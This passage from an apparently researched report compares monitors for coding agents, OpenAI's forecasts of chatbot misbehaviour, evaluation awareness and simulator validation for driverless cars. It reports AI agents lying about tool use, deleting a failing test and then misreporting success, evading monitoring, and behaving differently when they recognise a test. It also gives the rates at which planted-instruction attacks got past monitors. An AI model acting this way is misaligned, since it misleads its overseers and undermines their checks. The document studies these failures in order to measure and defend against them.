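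Apollo's monitor, Watcher Live, is closer in design to auto mode. Fixed rules decide about 55% of actions, a cheap model checks the rest, and a more expensive model decides the ones the cheap model flags. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives its error rates, which the table compares with those of the other two products.

| Product | Harmless actions blocked | Synthetic dangers missed | Real dangers missed |
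|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 0.4% of real actions | 5.7% of data leaks | 17% of overeager actions |
| Auto-review | 0.9% of real actions that users had approved | 9.7% of overeager actions | Not published |
| Watcher Live | None in a synthetic test | 7.1% of high-severity failures | Not published |

The products can't be ranked from this table because each company tested different actions and defined danger in its own way. OpenAI, for instance, counted every user approval as correct when it calculated its 0.9%. People approve nearly everything, so some of the denials counted as errors may have been right.

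Auto-review did much worse in the test by Trajectory Labs than its own results suggest. Trębacz and colleagues reported that it caught 99.3% of actions in which planted instructions led to a leak or hostile code. In the outside test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with it, so review reduced successful attacks by only about 69%. The two figures measure different things, partly because Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox and the outside test included browser tasks. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time its competitor Anthropic published the outside results.

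Apollo Research reports errors only for benign actions, with severities of 1 to 3, and for severities of 8 to 10, which leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge. Its example of a severity of 7 is a force-push over a repository's main branch, the kind of action that auto mode approved when it misread a user's consent. Apollo also chose Watcher Live's models and thresholds by their results on its own evaluations, so Watcher Live's error rates may be higher on new sessions.

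## Forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour checked after release

Before releasing a new model for ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast how often the model will misbehave across all its conversations. The forecast is a rate for the whole system, such as 25 hateful replies in every 100,000. The method doesn't score individual replies, whereas auto mode's classifier judges one action at a time.

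A forecast like this makes calibration easy to test. The company records the number, counts the misbehaviour after release and compares the two. Nobody did this for the drones' collision probabilities, and auto mode produces no probabilities to check.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

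1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the replies in every category. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

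Using the same graders for the forecast and the later check can hide the graders' errors. If they miss half of all hateful replies, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so a model that hid its intentions there could lower both rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It leaves out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

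Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts count bad replies without weighting them by severity.

### Two simpler forecasts for comparison

The simplest alternative is to assume that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. OpenAI also has tests called Challenging Prompts, which reuse real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, but it warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the test prompts about hate, but 0.039% of its replies in real use were hateful.

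To turn a test result x into a forecast rate q, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the test prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a probability p, and K of N real replies misbehave, the loss is

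$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

A lower loss is better. Common misbehaviours tend to influence the average most, because the same proportional error adds more to the loss when K is large.

### When OpenAI fixed the forecasts

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind, but OpenAI did not produce them entirely before release. In its summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI calls them pre-registered without mentioning the change.

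The dates matter because the results differ between versions. In the next table, a p-value is the probability that the replay would show at least this large an average advantage by chance if the two methods were equally good. A value above 0.5 means the replay did slightly worse.

| Version | Better than unchanged rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
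| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final version corrects two mistakes, both of which had favoured the replay. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

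So the replay probably forecasts rates better than the difficult prompts do, but the study found no overall advantage over assuming that nothing will change, which takes no work and no access to the new model.

### How close the rates were

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the replay separates common misbehaviours from rare ones, which is closer to ranking than to calibration, because the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were exactly ten times too low. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume unchanged rates.

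A better measure of calibration is the factor by which a forecast f misses the observed rate r, in either direction:

$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{f}{r},\frac{r}{f}\right)$$

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same also gives a median error of about 1.5. The table shows some of the individual rates per 100,000 replies.

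| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted nearly all of the increase. But the replay was wrong by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, all of them underestimates. Assuming that rates would not change produced errors that large in seven categories, but the worst was only about fivefold, compared with 21-fold for the replay.

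The replay had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Some of that difference is inevitable, because assuming no change is most accurate when rates change little.

### Predicting increases and decreases

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a new model will be worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested this on three successive releases, using the nine content categories that both the replay and Challenging Prompts cover. In 13 of those 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

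The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of the five were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any test prompt. The tests therefore predicted no direction, which counted as a wrong answer. This is a weakness of the tests, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. But it also means the gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category.

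Developers also don't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so they can't use the 92% to judge how far to trust a particular forecast. If we instead select the cases where the replay forecast a change of at least 1.5 times, the rounded published rates give 12 cases, and the replay got the direction right in 10. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

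### Calculator hacking and the unrealistic replay

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast from the replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but OpenAI observed 35.2. The rate with GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the replay predicted a fall when the rate actually rose. Calculator hacking does little direct harm, but an error of this size would matter a great deal for a more dangerous behaviour.

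A forecast can fail because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A replays conversations from model B, and r(A) is model A's real rate, then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

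In the first fraction, only the conversations differ. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures how unrealistic the replay is. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast exactly right by luck. This happens if changed conversations double the estimate and an unrealistic replay halves it.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so its lack of realism must account for at least an eightfold underestimate of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since corrected this.

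OpenAI can run the same check before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations and comparing the results with its real rates. For harassment, the published replayed rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, against 56.0 in real use. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same factor would have given about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. The check can show that a replay is unrealistic, but it doesn't provide a reliable correction. Scaling would have improved only four of the nine content forecasts for which both figures exist.

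The small effect of changed conversations may not last. All four models belonged to the same series, and people probably used them in similar ways. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract requests that no old conversation contains. Within a single release, a typical category's rate varied more from week to week than it changed between releases, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but they suggest that replaying only the most recent ones may be better.

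The replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. The test covered only this one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

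### Using old public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%.

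Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for categories such as deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

The results were much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identify six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have completed work, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two differently. The weakness is easy to explain, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single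 greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 checking the models' replies for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with results from both methods, the ranking almost exactly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests (rank correlation 0.97). They caution that both methods may mainly measure a model's general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They had no real-use rates for the other companies' models, so this comparison tests ranking but not calibration.

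Public recordings of coding agents could help with the categories where WildChat is weakest. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions, partly from the public dataset SWE-chat. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. These rates are per session, so we can't compare them directly with OpenAI's rates per reply.

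### Whether models recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises the test. OpenAI notes that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Ordinary validation can't reveal the resulting distribution shift, because the model may recognise every new test too.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how others would judge or oversee the model.

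| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

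Across all the ordinary tests, including two private ones not shown in the table, the separate copy recognised 98.9–100% of the conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The replays were as hard to recognise as real use. This is expected, because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. In the mathematics contest, GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned oversight in its reasoning, although the separate copy identified almost every problem as a test.

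The usual worry is that a test will underestimate the danger because the model behaves better when it recognises the test. This possibility alone makes a good result hard to interpret. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo said the model's low rate of misbehaviour was therefore not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned.

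Safety tests can also overestimate how badly a model will behave after release. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models in the study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misunderstood what a test was measuring.

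Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. Removing every sign of a test may therefore be less important than checking what the model thinks the test is for. The opposite effects also mean that developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by always assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

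### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A session may include hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and servers that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run its commands on live systems could also cause the harm that OpenAI is trying to forecast.

A language model can imitate the tools instead. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used this approach in ToolEmu (2023), which looked for risky behaviour by agents in an imitation sandbox. OpenAI's version gives the imitating model much more information:

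- the tool results from the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need a network
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues tested this on sessions drawn from about 120,000 in which OpenAI employees used Codex. A judge model saw a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of the four kinds of information, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all four. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. A different judge might still notice differences, because the researchers had tuned the imitation against this one over eight rounds, although they also improved the judge.

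A realistic session doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use. Forecasting rates for a new model is harder. If the new model takes a different route through a task, the original tool results are less useful, so the imitation is probably least accurate where the new model's behaviour has changed most.

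The replay method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of coding work. Williams and colleagues give no observed rates for GPT-5.5, so they haven't shown whether this forecast was calibrated. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on OpenAI employees' Codex sessions.

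## Which kinds of validation caught the failures

OpenAI exposed its largest forecasting error by recording its forecasts before it looked at the outcomes. Other kinds of tests exposed the errors in the other cases, and these tests differ greatly in the resources they require and what they can find.

| Test | Cost | When it can run | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test split | Almost nothing | As soon as there is data | Anything that differs outside the dataset |
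| Held-out source or task | Some extra training runs | Before release | Changes that no source in the collection contains |
| Paired runs in simulation and reality | Days of machine time, plus building the digital copy | Once there is a prototype | Dangers too rare or too destructive to stage |
| A few hardware runs | Tens of runs and some damage | Once there is a prototype | Failures rarer than a few per cent |
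| Recorded real events | Cheap to replay, but years to collect | Before release, if recordings exist | What would have happened if the system had acted |
| Forecast frozen before outcomes are seen | A large replay and a wait | Forecast before release, answer after it | Errors that affect the forecast and the later count equally |
| Outside evaluators | Fees, and access to the product | Before or after release | Dangers outside the scenarios they choose |
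| Accident investigation | Months of work, after someone may have been hurt | After the harm | Errors that haven't yet caused an accident |

The random split was the least useful form of validation. The detectors of harmful requests scored nearly perfectly on it, and their weakness appeared only when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. Holding out tasks exposed a similar weakness in the failure alarms for robot arms. Both of these tests require little more than extra computing, so there is rarely a good reason to skip them.

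Machines that move also need physical tests. Paired runs of the model car showed that its simulator missed some failures and exaggerated others. A handful of trials on real robots showed that policies exceeded cost limits they had met in simulation. In forest flights, a drone's collision predictor that had worked in a mine could fail on thin branches.

A few runs were enough because the errors were large. If a robot fails in half of its runs, there is a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs. If it fails in one run out of 100, there is a 95% chance that all five will succeed.

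The remaining failures were found in real use or by people outside the company. In recorded driving, a learned crash-risk score flagged most of the safe periods with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. Apollo's testers found attacks that Claude Code's auto mode let through. Federal investigators found that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her.

Most of these tests measure ranking much better than calibration. To check whether cases scored at 10% turn out to be dangerous 10% of the time, developers need cases in the proportions that occur in deployment, but test sets usually contain far too many dangerous ones. Only the tests that used frozen forecasts compared a predicted rate with the actual rate in deployment. Freezing the forecasts matters because people who know the outcome can easily favour the version that fits it.

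A paired test can also be falsely reassuring if it compares the wrong thing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm

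Suppose each trial has the same independent chance p of ending in harm. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that clean would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a danger of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a harmful outcome. At five minutes per trial, one robot would need almost three years of nonstop testing. A single harmful outcome raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

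Even a system that is safe enough will often fail this test. If its true chance of causing harm is 1 in 200,000 per trial, half the permitted rate, it still has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 300,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each Claude model in auto mode and failed every time. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks would be about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test provides only about as much evidence as 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%.

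Fatal crashes require far more miles. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* also puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and adds that a software change can require new evidence. A company that updates its cars every month will have collected most of its miles with software it no longer uses.

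Chatbot developers can replay 300,000 conversations much more easily, but then the grader's accuracy becomes the limit. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to check each one before concluding that there were no real failures.

### Accelerated testing

Developers can reduce the number of trials by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by surrounding a simulated car with aggressive drivers and converting the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic. If situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test, the estimated rate from N tests is

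$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 encounters. Engineers run 10,000 simulated encounters and make half of them cut-ins, which produces about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about five million encounters to produce as many crashes.

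The estimate is only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic that supplies p(x). If one encounter in 200 is really a cut-in, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. More tests won't reveal the mistake, because they only narrow the error bars around the wrong number.

The saving also depends on knowing in advance which situations are dangerous. The example includes only 5,000 ordinary encounters. With no crashes among them, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.06% on their crash rate, 60 times the estimated overall rate. A single crash in an ordinary encounter would have a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002 and would raise the estimate 21-fold.

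A situation that the traffic model leaves out, such as a pickup towed backwards, adds nothing to the estimate however dangerous it is. Reweighting situations by how often they occur doesn't correct unrealistic crashes either, so the learned traffic that crashed far too often at one Leeds intersection would still be wrong.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Similar weights can repair a threshold set by conformal prediction when new cases don't resemble the held-out examples. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to cases where the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't. Each example gets a weight w(x), which is how common its input is in deployment divided by how common it is in the calibration data. For a false-alarm limit α, the new threshold is the smallest score t for which

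$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})}\ge 1-\alpha$$

where s_i is the score of example i and x_new is the new case.

Suppose engineers have 99 safe runs of a robot, 90 by day and nine at night, and every night run scored higher than every day run. To limit false alarms to 10%, the ordinary method sets the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest score, which is the highest daytime score. If half of the runs in deployment are at night, nearly all of those will set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate will be about 50%.

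Reweighting counts each day run as 0.55 of a run and each night run as 5.5 runs. This raises the threshold to the highest or second-highest night score, depending on the new run's weight, and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 5%.

The cost is a smaller effective sample. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting makes the actual error rate vary more from one calibration set to another. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

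$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the 99 runs are worth about 33, and the threshold rests on only nine night runs.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method works only if engineers know the weights and the same input carries the same chance of harm in deployment as in training. It therefore can't correct for concept shift, such as when there is ice that a collision predictor doesn't detect.

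Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from calibration inputs. This needs no labels, but the two sets must overlap. With sources as easy to tell apart as Fomin's prompt datasets, most calibration prompts would probably get a weight close to zero, and a few would determine the threshold.

The standard method also assumes that the deployment inputs don't depend on the data used to build the system. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses an extension for cases where they do, which is known as feedback covariate shift. Optimising a policy against a learned danger estimate causes this kind of shift, because the policy's actions then determine which situations it meets.

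Dejavu, the 2026 method that reweights a robot's recorded costs, works under better conditions because engineers know how often the current and new policies choose each action and can calculate the weights exactly. It still had to cap the largest weights.

### Thresholds that adapt to errors

If nobody can model the shift, engineers can let the threshold respond to its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a false-alarm limit α, it keeps a working limit α_t and changes it after each safe run:

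$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. The next table uses a 10% limit, a step size of 0.05 and 99 earlier safe runs.

| Safe run | Outcome | Working limit afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10% | 90th smallest score |
| 1 | False alarm | 5.5% | 95th |
| 2 | False alarm | 1% | 99th |
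| 3 | No alarm | 1.5% | 99th |
| 4 | No alarm | 2% | 98th |

A false alarm lowers the working limit by 4.5 points and a quiet run raises it by 0.5, so it stays level when one safe run in ten sets off an alarm. Adding up the steps over T runs gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working limit can't fall far below zero, because the alarm then stops sounding and causes no more false alarms. In this example, the average false-alarm rate over 100 safe runs can't exceed 13%, whatever has changed.

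That guarantee doesn't cover missed dangers. A third false alarm in a row would lower the working limit to −3.5% and silence the alarm until nine safe runs had passed. The alarm would miss any danger that arose in the meantime, even though the average false-alarm rate would still look acceptable.

A larger step makes the threshold adjust faster but also fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift. Unlike an earlier guarantee from Gibbs and Candès, the method's short-term guarantee doesn't require knowing that size beforehand.

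Both methods need feedback soon after each case on whether the alarm was right, which is often impossible to get with harm. Missing labels can even push the threshold the wrong way. Suppose engineers use the same rule to limit missed dangers to 10%, but learn about dangers only by reviewing alarms. They then know only about the dangers the alarm caught, so err_t is always 0. The rule raises the permitted miss rate by half a percentage point after each caught danger, and after 180 of them the rate reaches 100% and the alarm stops sounding.

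Late labels make the threshold overshoot. Suppose labels arrive 50 runs late, and new conditions raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%. About 20 false alarms occur before the threshold changes. The labels for the first few silence the alarm, but the later labels keep lowering the working limit until it reaches about −65%. Unless engineers restrict how far the limit can fall, the alarm stays silent for more than 170 runs.

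In 2026, Abbasi and colleagues tested a label-free reset on detectors of hijacked agents. The reset adjusts the threshold so that the alarm sounds as often as before, but it helped only partly. It also assumes that attacks are as common as before. If attacks became more frequent, it would raise the threshold and let more of them through.

The SAFECAST experiments on robot arms in the same year used a simpler method: they set the threshold again on labelled runs of the physical arm. Someone has to watch and label the runs, but the method doesn't depend on estimated weights or constant, prompt feedback.

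### Evidence that a driving simulator is credible

Regulators have to decide how far to trust a simulator when a carmaker offers simulated tests as evidence of safety. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must:

- compare the simulator with real data, for example on detection rates, vehicle positions, time-to-collision and the moment braking starts
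- set a threshold for how closely the two must agree, and justify it for the purpose of the test
- find out which parameters affect the results most, and estimate numerical errors
- work out how uncertain the results are, and add safety margins where necessary
- document all of this in a "simulation handbook"

The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of its own, but doesn't have to.

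The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the simulator requirements unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for cars with automated valet parking, so that the EU can approve them without the usual limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year.

The EU rules let manufacturers choose both the measurements and the threshold for agreement. A manufacturer that compared only steering angles could have approved the model car's simulator. The rules also require enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform equally well in other scenarios, which no finite number of tests can prove. The suggested measurements don't include whether the car's own danger estimates match what happens.

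Other parts of the regulation partly make up for this. The track tests cover both kinds of error, since the car must avoid a pedestrian crossing its lane and must not brake hard for something harmless such as a manhole cover. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on safety-related events per hour or kilometre, and show that performance is consistent with what it was before the car went on sale. This resembles checking a forecast fixed before deployment, if the earlier assessment gave a rate precise enough for later data to contradict.

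The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) already covered simulator credibility for driver-assistance systems.

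The new rules come in two forms. One is Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a notice dated 30 July 2026, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026. The other is a global technical regulation. Each signatory, including the United States, decides how to bring it into national law (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

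According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document a simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism but calls for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for the simulator company rFpro, which benefits if carmakers buy more realistic simulators.

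*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells testing software, adds that assessors will judge simulated, track and road tests together. Manufacturers must define how they measure coverage of the conditions a car will meet, set targets and justify any gaps.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe) and on monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits a field where no single test is enough, but it makes the reviewer's independence more important.

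Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become unreviewed declarations by manufacturers unless independent experts assess them. The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in after the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports also asked that companies report the miles their systems drive along with their crashes, because calculating a crash rate requires both.
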